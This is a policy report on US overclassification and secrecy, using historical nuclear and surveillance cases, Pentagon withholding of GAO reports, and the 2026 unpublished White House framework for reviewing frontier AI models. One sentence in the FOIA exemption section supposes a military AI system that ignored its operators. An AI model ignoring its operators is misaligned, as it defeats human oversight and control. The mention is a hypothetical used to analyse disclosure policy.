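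Reversal rates also depend on who is judging. Leonard said that in freedom of information lawsuits the courts defer to the executive branch almost without exception, so overclassification would seem barely to exist if judged by court rulings alone. But Blanton found that agencies almost always released something during the extra reviews that a lawsuit brings. "We lose the final decision, but we get documents," he told Congress. The panel's 60 per cent is good evidence that review from outside the agency often changes the outcome, but it can't show how often it would do so for documents nobody asks about.

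### Counting decisions

For many years ISOO also published the number of classification decisions. The last count, for fiscal year 2017, was 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026). That is roughly 840 derivative decisions for every original one. ISOO then stopped publishing government-wide totals because the agencies' data were too poor and inconsistent to be useful.

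The Moynihan Commission had already warned that the 1995 count of classification decisions, about 3.5 million, was "an extremely rough estimate". Agencies counted decisions for a sample period and multiplied, but they sampled at different times and for different lengths of time. A single decision might cover a one-page memo or a document of several hundred pages.

Computers made classification decisions even harder to count consistently. Suppose an analyst emails a secret paragraph to ten colleagues on a classified network, and six reply with the paragraph still attached. All seven emails need classification markings, so one agency might count seven derivative decisions, while another might count only finished reports and record none. Neither agency has created a new secret, because all seven emails contain the same one.

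The growth in the totals is therefore hard to interpret. Blanton told Congress that decisions had risen from 9 million in 2001 to 14 million in 2003, the highest number since ISOO began collecting the data, and he concluded that secrecy was "skyrocketing". By 2017 the total was more than three times the 2003 figure. But about 6 per cent of decisions in the early 1990s were original, which implies roughly 210,000 original decisions in 1995. Between 1995 and 2017, original decisions fell by more than two-thirds while derivative decisions rose about fifteenfold. Officials in 2017 were therefore probably creating fewer new categories of secret than in 1995 and repeating them far more often, though some of the repetition may just be email.

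Politicians have since described these decisions as documents. At the 2023 hearing, Peters said that the government created 50 million new classified documents every year, apparently relying on the count from six years earlier. Senator Rand Paul gave the year of the count but also described the decisions as documents.

Even a perfect count would not show how many decisions were mistaken. The ratio of 840 to one explains why a low error rate at the top can coexist with a high one below. Suppose an agency makes ten original decisions, nine of them sound. The tenth adds a harmless fact to a classification guide that everyone consults daily, and 900 of the agency's next 1,000 documents are secret only because they mention that fact. If Shays had asked this agency whether it had a 10 per cent problem or a 90 per cent problem, either answer would have been correct, because 10 per cent of its original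 decisions were mistaken and 90 per cent of those documents were needlessly secret.

### Costs and backlogs

The latest official estimate of what classification costs is also for 2017. The government spent $18.39 billion on it that year, according to testimony published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. That figure leaves out what private contractors spent protecting classified information. The Moynihan Commission's estimate for 1995, at least $5.6 billion, included contractors, so the true increase was larger than the difference between the two figures. The 2003 figure, more than $6.5 billion, left out the CIA's costs because they were themselves classified.

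Nobody can tell from these totals how much the government spends on protecting secrets that don't need it. If half of all secrets were declassified, the government would still need most of its vaults, guards and secure networks for the other half, so it would save much less than $9 billion. The estimates also leave out indirect harm, such as when an analyst misses a threat because they couldn't get another agency's report. This harm may well outweigh the spending.

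The Air Force made one of the plainest recent official admissions of overclassification in August 2026, when it asked industry for ideas on a new system for managing classification. It said that hundreds of its officials with original classification authority relied on outdated programmes. This contributed to "high error rates and frequent overclassification", in the words of ExecutiveGov, a trade news site that summarised another outlet's reporting on the notice. An agency has little reason to invent such a fault, but one seeking to replace a system will naturally emphasise its failings. "Error" can also include marking a document too low, and ExecutiveGov gives no rate.

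The Air Force also reported a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. One reviewer reading 500 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 1,120 years to clear it. Some of those pages surely still contain real secrets, so the backlog measures how much is unreviewed, not how much is overclassified. But it makes Crowell's point about age more serious, because old secrets accumulate faster than anyone can check whether they still matter.

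### What each figure measures

The estimates differ so much partly because they rely on different meanings of overclassification.

| Source | Figure | Which meaning it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISOO's review of documents, 1992 | 1.5% wrong, 1.7% questionable | Fails the legal standard, under a permissive order |
| ISOO's audit of withdrawn records, 2006 | 24% wrong, 12% questionable | Fails the legal standard at the time of the audit, including information that once met it |
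| Appeals panel | About 60% reversed, at least in part | Mostly secret for too long |
| Agencies' own reviews on request | 92% released, at least in part | Mostly secret for too long |
| Haave | 50% | Fails the standard and secret for too long, mixed together |
| Leonard's estimate | Over 50% | Meets the standard but does more good if released |
| Crowell | 10–20% at first, 80–90% later | Fails the standard at first, secret for too long later |
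| McDaniel | 90% | None directly, since he was describing officials' purposes |
| Kean | 60–75% | Fails the standard |
| Dempsey | 95% | Fails the standard or marked too high, mixed together |
| Seitz task force | Up to 90% of technical information | Does more good if released |
| House staff, 1985 | About 90% | Would fail a stricter standard that Congress never adopted |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, and the range between the officials' highest and lowest guesses has no statistical basis. A useful percentage would have to specify whether it counted facts, pages, documents or decisions. The Moynihan Commission's staff once received an agenda that an intelligence agency had classified in full because one word revealed a secret relationship. That agenda would count as a properly classified document, even though nearly all of its words were overclassified.

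A random sample of about 1,070 documents would be enough to estimate the overall rate of overclassification to within three percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. ISOO read ten times that many in 1992. But nobody has a list of all classified documents from which to draw the sample. The reviewers would also need access to every agency's secrets, independence from those agencies, and some agreement about what counts as damage.

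Even without a percentage, the evidence shows that overclassification is not trivial. If ISOO's 1992 rate had held in 2017, officials would have made about 735,000 unjustified markings that year, though many would have been copies of the same mistake. The 2006 audit and the appeals panel suggest that the rate is much higher for older records.

There are also hints that overclassification varies by subject in a way that matters for an AI project. Crowell thought officials were mostly right to classify weapons and advanced technology at first, but that they heavily overclassified analysts' conclusions for fear of revealing their sources. Erwin Griswold, who as solicitor general had argued the government's case for stopping newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, took a similar view in 1989. He wrote that publishing facts about past events, other than details of weapons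 systems, very rarely put national security at real risk. In 2023 Senator Paul complained that the government had "classified the conclusion" of the FBI and the Energy Department that the COVID-19 pandemic had probably begun with a laboratory leak.

By analogy, officials would be right to classify model weights but much too quick to classify the project's conclusions about danger. The main disagreement comes from the Seitz task force, which thought the government could benefit from releasing most of its technical secrets too. Nobody has compared the two kinds of information in a systematic sample, so the evidence for this pattern is the impressions of a few people who had read many secrets.

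## Whether secrecy about a technology has spread to policy

Officials can classify far too much information without extending secrecy to new subjects. If a shipyard marks a page Secret whenever it mentions a harmless fact about submarine paint, the number of classified pages grows quickly, but the submarines' cost, their accidents and the reasons for building them could all stay public. Estimates of how much is overclassified therefore can't show whether secrecy about model weights would spread to decisions about risk. Programmes that began with a technical secret almost everyone thinks was worth keeping provide better evidence, because historians can check whether the policies, mistakes and legal arguments around it also became secret.

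### The atomic bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created Restricted Data, the category of nuclear information that is secret by law. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill had emphasised the spread of scientific knowledge. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada seeking atomic secrets, his committee rewrote the section on information to emphasise control. The new Atomic Energy Commission could release any data it judged safe to publish.

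The commission soon had such a reason. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the bomb project injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to learn how quickly the body excretes it, so that they could set safety limits for workers. There is little evidence that the patients knew what they were receiving. Secrecy about the experiments at first had a sound technical basis, because the existence of plutonium was secret until August 1945.

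That basis had gone by 17 April 1947, when Colonel O. G. Haywood, an army officer working for the commission, sent its reviewers a short memorandum called "Medical Experiments on Humans". He told them to release no document on such experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Three reports up for declassification carried the lowest marking then in use, and he wanted them raised to Secret. He exempted papers on radioactive treatments that helped patients. Those papers dealt with much the same science, so he was separating documents by how embarrassing they were.

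The harm Haywood described would have come from Americans learning what their government had done, not from anything the Soviet Union could have learned. A committee that President Clinton appointed to investigate the experiments concluded in 1995 that fear of embarrassment and lawsuits had motivated some of the secrecy. Haywood's defenders can say that he was protecting a three-month-old agency from a scandal that might have crippled the weapons programme as the Cold War began. His memorandum noted that the commission's general manager had prohibited further experiments of this kind.

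The decision on whether to build the hydrogen bomb was closer to the kind an AI project would face. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission's scientific advisers under Robert Oppenheimer unanimously recommended against an all-out effort to build it. They did so in secret, and the public learned of the question mainly because a senator let it slip on television. President Truman announced in January 1950 that work would continue, but nobody outside the government could read the advisers' objections until the 1970s. When the physicist Hans Bethe criticised the project in Scientific American that spring, the commission demanded cuts and had about 3,000 printed copies destroyed. Bethe maintained that the technical information it objected to was already public.

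Officials had some reason to withhold the advisers' report, because its estimate of the odds of building a working bomb within five years would have interested Soviet planners. But they could have left out the estimate and published the moral and strategic objections, which took up much of the report. Instead, the best arguments against the president's publicly known decision stayed secret for a generation.

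Sometimes the finding about risk was hard to separate from the technical secret. In 1946 three physicists at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, wrote up their calculations on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that it could not, but called further work on the question "highly desirable". The paper stayed classified until the 1970s. It relied on the physics of fusion, which the laboratory was studying for the hydrogen bomb, so releasing the full argument might have helped a rival. A rival would have learned very little from the conclusion alone, but outsiders could not have checked it.

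### A plane crash in Georgia

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment, and nine of the thirteen people aboard died. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, arguing at first that accident investigations depend on witnesses who can speak frankly, and then that the plane had been on a highly secret mission. It would not show the report even to the trial judge in private, so he ruled for the widows.

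The Supreme Court reversed him by six votes to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), without reading the report. The court held that the government may withhold evidence if there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets. It also noted that the widows could question the surviving crew members. The widows settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

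In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report through a website that sold old accident records. It described an engine fire and recorded that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own technical orders required. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. A legitimate secret about electronics had therefore kept evidence of a maintenance failure out of court for half a century.

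The families sued again, alleging that the Air Force had deceived the courts. They lost in the trial court and, in 2005, on appeal in *Herring v. United States*. The appeals court required proof that an officer of the court had intentionally lied to the judges, a demanding standard. It found that the officials' sworn statements could reasonably be read to mean that the report revealed sensitive facts about the B-29 itself, rather than about the equipment, and that they were not false on that reading. The trial judge had also thought, in line with the mosaic theory, that details of the bomber's mechanical faults might have helped an enemy around 1950. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

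These rulings establish only that nobody proved a deliberate lie, not that the secrecy was wise. Someone can keep a harmless document secret without lying if they sincerely imagine a way it might do harm. Protecting frank accident reporting is also a serious concern, and a private AI laboratory could make the same argument about its own incident reports. But that argument would apply just as well to a crash with nothing secret on board. In *Reynolds* the secrecy spread because two officials' description of a document was accepted in place of the document itself, and no judge compared the two.

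### The secret meaning of a public law

Secrecy about surveillance methods came to cover how a court interpreted the law. The public text of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, as amended, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court meets in secret and at that time normally heard only from the government. From May 2006 it accepted that the call records of nearly everyone in the United States were relevant. The government argued that analysts could find a suspect's contacts only by searching the whole collection. The records showed the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said.

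The government had an ordinary reason for secrecy, because suspects who knew which companies supplied records might avoid those companies. But its applications to the court described a classified programme, so the court's orders, which set out what "relevant" meant, were classified too. When Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, most voters did not know what it now allowed. Senator Ron Wyden, who did know, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government interpreted it, but he could not reveal the interpretation. They learned in June 2013, when the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden gave one of the orders to the Guardian.

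Defenders of the programme had a better argument than Haywood did. Announcing that the law permitted the collection of everybody's records would have revealed that the government was probably collecting them. All three branches of government also knew about the programme, and the administration had written briefing papers for members of Congress before the votes. These safeguards were weaker than they sounded. The House Intelligence Committee did not share the 2011 paper with members outside the committee, and the surveillance court did not explain its reading of the statute in an opinion until August 2013, seven years after it first approved the collection.

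Outsiders could contest the interpretation only after the leak. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, although several other judges had thought it lawful. An independent oversight board had reported in 2014 that it found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the collection made a concrete difference to an investigation. The board had the benefit of hindsight, and officials in 2006 could reasonably have hoped the programme would be more useful.

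This is the clearest of these cases of secrecy spreading from a method to a policy, and also the one in which the method and the policy were hardest to separate. The government could have published a hypothetical legal opinion explaining that a whole database may be "relevant" if investigators need to search all of it, but alert readers would have guessed why. Officials therefore had to choose between revealing part of a method and letting a secret court decide what a public statute meant, and for seven years they left the decision to the court.

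### Withholding what is not classified

An agency can mark a document as controlled unclassified information (CUI) to keep it from the public without classifying it. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* explains that the marking does not by itself justify refusing a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency still needs one of the act's nine exemptions. But it can use the marking to block a report that it or another agency would otherwise have published.

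The Defense Department has used the marking freely. Greg Williams, a former contractor who now works at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told CBS News that the usual advice had been to apply it when in doubt. In 2022 the department cut most information about the readiness of its F-35 fighter jets from the public version of a test report, including kinds of data it had released in earlier years. Breaking Defense (2022) found that the department was even treating the aircraft's current weapons as controlled information.

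A year later the department used the marking to block a whole report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, on delays in building the Columbia class of nuclear missile submarines. At least one important fact about the schedule was evidently safe to disclose. Nine days after GAO released the report's title, the navy secretary publicly told a House panel that the planned construction time had grown by about six months, to 84 months, according to The Day's *Pentagon muzzles GAO's doubts about Columbia class submarine construction schedule* (2023).

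In 2026 the department also restricted GAO's annual report on the F-35, a programme expected to cost $1.6 trillion. GAO completed the report on 25 June, but the public can see only its title. Jon Ludwigson, the GAO director who supervised the work, confirmed this in *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by the South China Morning Post. He said it was the first year that "any of our acquisition reviews" had been found to contain CUI and restricted from release. He presumably meant the F-35 reviews, since GAO's submarine report had already been restricted.

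The department did not block GAO's much broader yearly review of American weapons programmes, the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which came out on 2 July. It did not close off all scrutiny of the F-35 either. Two weeks before the withheld report, GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reported that the share of time the jets could fly at least one of their missions had fallen from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025.

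The withheld report would probably have covered late deliveries and delayed upgrades. The 2025 edition found that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had delivered 110 aircraft the previous year, all late, by an average of 238 days. *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) recounts these findings. It also reports that a British minister told Parliament in September that his department had not seen the new edition, although Britain flies the aircraft.

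The Pentagon has not said which information in the report needed protection, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*. It may have had a good reason to withhold the report, because the programme is adding new weapons and electronics, and an enemy would like to know which of them don't work yet. The Pentagon had a stronger reason when it classified an earlier F-35 test report, which assessed how the jet would fare against particular air defences. According to Capaccio of Bloomberg, that report also covered how easily crews could maintain the aircraft, and the test office would say only that the Pentagon might release an unclassified summary.

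Government Executive's *GAO Gets More Transparent By Publishing List of Restricted Reports* (2015) reports GAO's explanation that the audited agency determines whether a report contains classified or controlled information. The department was therefore deciding whether the public could read criticism of it. The four congressional committees that oversee defence still received the F-35 report, so only public scrutiny was lost. GAO often publishes a second version of a restricted report with the sensitive parts removed, and could still do so here if the department agreed.

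### The 2026 proposal to widen FOIA's exemptions

In late June 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for the power to withhold some CUI from FOIA requesters. *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes the proposed test. The CUI would have to be "national security information", meaning that its release would reveal vulnerabilities an enemy could exploit to cause significant disruption or damage. The defence secretary would also have to decide in writing that the harm from disclosure outweighed the public interest.

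The secretary would control all three of these conditions, so they are less strict than they sound. The proposal would let the secretary designate information as CUI without the separate legal basis that present rules require, or designate it as national security information. The committee, which defends journalists and opposes the proposal, notes that the proposal has no ban on hiding lawbreaking or embarrassment and no date on which the secrecy ends. Obama's classification order has both. The new power would also override state public records laws when the department had shared the information with a state or local government.

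The Pentagon's press secretary told CBS News that the exemption would bring "more uniform protection and more consistent withholding decisions". CBS News reported that existing exemptions already cover much of what the department wants to protect, and that the proposal does not explain why they are insufficient. There was a gap in 2011, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* that an exemption for personnel rules did not let the Navy withhold maps showing how far an explosion at its munitions depot could reach. Congress closed it that year with a narrow exemption for information about the security of military infrastructure, which also requires the defence secretary to weigh the public interest. The department could argue that it now wants the same arrangement for other weaknesses, but "vulnerabilities" in military operations covers far more than the safety of depots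 and would include most honest criticism of a weapon.

A finding that a military AI system was easy to deceive, or that it had ignored its operators, would clearly fit the proposed definition. The secretary could then withhold the finding without classifying it or ever having to set a release date. Someone who sued for its release might persuade a court that the secretary had skipped a step, but a judge would be very unlikely to reweigh the harm against the public interest.

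More than 40 press freedom and civil rights groups wrote to members of the House Oversight Committee opposing the proposal, according to Common Dreams. By mid-November 2026, Congress had neither adopted it nor agreed on a final defence bill that could include it. The House had passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not taken up its own after an attempt to begin debate failed. The proposal reached Congress after the armed services committees had drafted both bills, so supporters would have had to add it on the House floor or in the private negotiations over a final text. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that the negotiations were continuing and that both bills would expire if Congress did not finish by 3 January 2027.

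### When the government published

On the evening of 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released a long account of how it had made the bomb. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had been writing it since 1944 for General Leslie Groves, who headed the project and was famously strict about secrecy. The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission, described the methods the project had tried for producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and named the main sites. It left out the design of the bombs and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens are responsible for national policy and need information to carry out that responsibility.

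Groves and his scientific adviser Richard Tolman had drawn up written rules for what Smyth could include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to scientists. It also had to be widely known already, have no real bearing on making bombs, or be discoverable within about a year by a small group in a good university laboratory. The last test is useful because it depends on how much time publication would save a rival. An AI project could estimate this for each finding in a risk assessment.

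Groves himself wanted the report published because thousands of scientists were about to go home and talk. The report set a clear limit on what they could say, since they could discuss anything in it but had to keep quiet about the rest. Groves used publication to protect the remaining secrets, much as the Moynihan Commission later recommended.

Critics complained that the report showed the Soviet Union which methods had worked and so spared it some expensive mistakes. Soviet publishers printed tens of thousands of copies in translation. The damage is hard to estimate, because Soviet spies had already supplied much more detailed information, including a description of the plutonium bomb. A later edition dropped a remark that some products of fission could stop a reactor, but this seems to have backfired, because Soviet readers reportedly noticed the omission.

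The Smyth Report is good evidence that a government can keep design details secret and publish the rest. It is weaker evidence about policy, because it came out after the bomb had been built and used, and it did not reproduce the arguments over whether to use it. During the war, nearly everything about the project was secret, even from most of Congress. An AI project that followed this example would not publish its reasoning until shortly after it released the model.

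The opening of civilian reactor technology went further. President Eisenhower proposed international cooperation on nuclear power in December 1953, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors. At a conference in Geneva in August 1955, American scientists presented hundreds of papers, many of them newly declassified, and showed visitors a working reactor. Bomb designs, submarine reactors and uranium enrichment technology stayed secret. The law still treated information about nuclear power as Restricted Data unless the commission released it, but secrecy shrank because companies needed the information to build reactors and Eisenhower wanted to offer other countries something the Soviet Union could not.

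At first the commission was open about the danger too. In 1957 it published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory which estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress was then considering a law to limit the industry's liability for accidents, so a frightening estimate was useful to the industry's supporters. When Brookhaven revisited the question in 1964 and 1965, reactors were larger, and the estimate of deaths rose to as many as 45,000. The commission withheld the new results until 1973, when it released the papers under threat of a lawsuit.

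The commission could say that the second study was unfinished and gave no reliable probability for such an accident, but the first study had not given one either. Neither study needed secrecy on military grounds. The commission had opened the technology to the public and then withheld a finding about its risks simply by not publishing it, which a rule limiting only classification would not have prevented.

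### What separates the cases

The records differ in how easily officials could have separated them from a real technical secret, and in whether anyone powerful wanted them public.

| Record | Could officials have separated it from the technical secret? | Who wanted it public? | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on human experiments, 1947 | Yes | Apparently nobody in charge | Gradually, over several decades |
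| Advice against the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Mostly | Some of the scientists | Declassified in the 1970s |
| B-29 accident report, 1948 | Mostly | The widows | Declassified, then found in 2000 |
| Legal basis for collecting call records, 2006 | Hardly | A few senators | Leaked in 2013 |
| Smyth Report, 1945 | Yes, under written rules | The project's own director | Published as planned |
| Reactor accident study, 1957 | Yes | Supporters of a liability law | Published as planned |
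| Second reactor study, 1965 | Yes | Critics of the industry | Released under threat of a lawsuit |
| GAO's F-35 report, 2026 | Probably, since earlier editions were public | GAO's usual practice was to publish | Still withheld in September 2026 |

Officials withheld several records that were easy to separate, so technical difficulty doesn't seem to explain most secrecy about policy. The column on who wanted publication fits the outcomes better. Both records that came out as planned served the purposes of people with the power to release them, while the people who wanted the others released had to sue, wait or rely on a leak. The two reactor studies are the most useful comparison, because the same agency commissioned them from the same laboratory on the same subject. The overall pattern supports the view that incentives matter more than the nature of the information, though eight records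 chosen for their interest can't establish it.

Separating sensitive information from the rest can also be harder than outsiders expect. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the co-owner of a small manufacturer complained at a House hearing in November 2026 that the Pentagon marks too much as controlled unclassified information. But she also said that engineers can't neatly remove the sensitive parts of a drawing without losing details a supplier needs. A drawing is an extreme example. Most policy papers contain whole paragraphs that make sense without the technical ones, although the legal opinion on call records had none.

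When officials decide what to publish also matters. Groves decided while the project was still running and had a text ready before the news broke. In the cases that went badly, an official decided what to do with a document after learning that it was embarrassing. An AI project that promised in advance to publish every risk assessment in a fixed format would be closer to Groves's position, if it could not easily abandon the promise when the first bad result arrived.

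Cases like these also come from a biased sample, because historians write more about scandals than about programmes where nothing went wrong. Suppose a government runs 50 secret technical programmes and secrecy spreads to policy in five of them. If historians write about all five but only one of the other 45, secrecy will have spread in five of the six published cases, or 83 per cent, although the true rate is 10 per cent.

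The sample can mislead in the other direction too. Nobody can write about a policy that has been successfully kept secret, so some of the quiet programmes may still have secret policies. If secrecy had also spread unnoticed in 20 of those 45, the true rate would be 50 per cent. The famous cases are therefore good evidence that secrecy can spread and of how it spreads, but we can learn very little from them about how often it does.

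A series of similar documents gives a fairer picture than a collection of scandals because it includes the years when nothing happened. GAO has reviewed the F-35's development and production every year since 2005. The public could read the first 21 reports, including some that were very embarrassing to the Pentagon, but not the twenty-second. That is a low rate of withholding for a programme with many real secrets. Still, the Pentagon had kept the authority to withhold reports, and two decades of routine publication did not stop it from blocking this one.

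## The unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier models

In the summer of 2026, the US government wrote rules for reviewing the most capable AI models before their release, but chose not to publish the rules. President Trump had ordered secrecy for one part of this work, the tests of what a model can do in a cyberattack. He had not ordered anyone to classify the review rules, which are closer to policy. The episode is therefore a test of whether secrecy spreads from a technical matter to the decisions around it.

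### What Executive Order 14409 makes secret

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It assigned two tasks to several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The agencies had 60 days to complete both tasks.

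Under Section 3(a), the agencies must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Section 3(b) tells them to "design a voluntary framework with AI developers". Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early partly so that the operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

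The order uses the word "classified" only once, to describe the benchmarking process. It is less clear whether the threshold must also be secret, because officials could use a secret process to set a threshold and then announce it. Most readers have assumed that the threshold is secret, which makes practical sense because an adversary would learn something about the tests from a published threshold, and a developer would learn how to stay just below it.

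Section 3(b) makes the government's access to a model subject to "appropriate confidentiality" and "nondisclosure requirements", along with protection for intellectual property. These terms protect the developer's property while officials examine it. They do not require the framework itself to be secret, just as keeping tax returns confidential does not require keeping the tax rules secret.

The order doesn't require anyone to publish anything about the reviews either. Suppose a company gives the NSA a new model on 1 September. The NSA finds that the model crosses the threshold, officials and the company agree on 15 customers to receive it first, and everyone else gets it on 1 November. Neither side would ever have to tell the public that the review took place, what the NSA found, who the 15 customers were or whether officials asked for changes.

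Some of this reticence is older than the order, so classified benchmarks can't have caused it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements, under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the Commerce Department's standards institute access to new models, did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

### The testing centre stops publishing

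The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government body within the same standards institute, was already testing AI models and publishing some of the results. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that the Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

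Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He cited CAISI's September 2025 and May 2026 evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These evaluations compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security weaknesses in the Chinese models.

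If officials had wanted only to hide embarrassing findings, they would have had good reason to keep allowing reports like these. A complete halt looks more like a general precaution, or an attempt to bring the centre under control, than selective concealment. It also goes well beyond the order, which calls for secrecy only about a process for testing cyber capabilities, while comparisons of Chinese and American models cover much more than that. The scope of secrecy has expanded without any classification, because the centre can just not publish.

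The agencies' 60 days, the reported reason for the halt, ended on 1 August, but the centre was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

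The centre's weakness may also explain some of the silence. It had lost staff, had no permanent leader and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so it might have published little even with permission. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

### The decision not to publish the framework

A White House official confirmed to reporters on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework on time, but wouldn't describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official said the fact that "things are unclassified" did not mean the White House was "going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

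The next day officials took invited companies through the framework at the White House. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. Three people told Axios that only companies in the process would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Other developers, researchers and allied governments would have to guess what the framework contained. The officials also told the companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework later that month, according to the news site Semafor.

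Some of the contents leaked within hours. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defined a covered model as a closed one (whose developer does not release the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in highly secure environments, with access limited to a few employees and logged in detail. Officials from several agencies would take part. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so the framework may reveal little about the months of internal use before then.

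Critics with very different politics objected. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, wrote in an X post quoted by Forlini that the country couldn't have "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating "de facto licensing" behind closed doors. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public could not judge the tests or see who had shaped the framework. Semafor also reported that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

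The review is voluntary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model, so a company can decline to take part. That makes the framework less objectionable than a secret law. But a developer might hesitate to refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic. On 12 June, before the framework existed, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under its export control powers, and within 90 minutes the company suspended worldwide access to two of its models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

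A columnist at Semafor offered two better defences of the secrecy. One is that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new models, which could help with both cyberattacks and cyber defence, and any government would want to keep this work private. The other is that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so people shouldn't assume officials are concealing an impressive method. "There isn't a ball to hide yet," the columnist wrote, while conceding that the secrecy did not inspire confidence.

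The head start is a good reason to conceal what the NSA learns from a model but a poor reason to conceal the rules of access, because foreign governments can already read in the published order that American officials may get models up to 30 days early. The other argument fits the leaked account of a document with vague definitions. But if the framework contains so little, publishing it would barely help an adversary, and it would let outsiders see how much work remained. Officials might well prefer to avoid that, so the argument explains the secrecy better than it justifies it. De Mooy's proposal to publish the rules of review while keeping the benchmarks secret would protect nearly everything the columnist thought valuable.

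### The lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent four agencies its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). The group asked for the framework and wanted to know who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. It asked the same about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had set up in July under another part of the order.

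The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, replied ten days later that it would need more than the usual 20 days because of limited resources. The White House science office asked the group to send its request by another route. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau did not answer the group's request for faster handling in time. These details come from one side's account, the *Complaint* (2026) that began Protect Democracy's lawsuit on 1 September.

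In its complaint, Protect Democracy asked for what it called the procedural and contractual architecture around the benchmarks and thresholds. It did not ask for the benchmarks or thresholds themselves, and wrote that it "does not seek classified information". It also argued that delay would defeat the purpose of disclosure, because companies were releasing new models every few weeks or months and the government would apply the hidden rules to each one. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed the same day, asked the court to order faster handling.

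On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished. Five days later, in a joint report to the court, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the cyber director's office refused to release the key documents despite the September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

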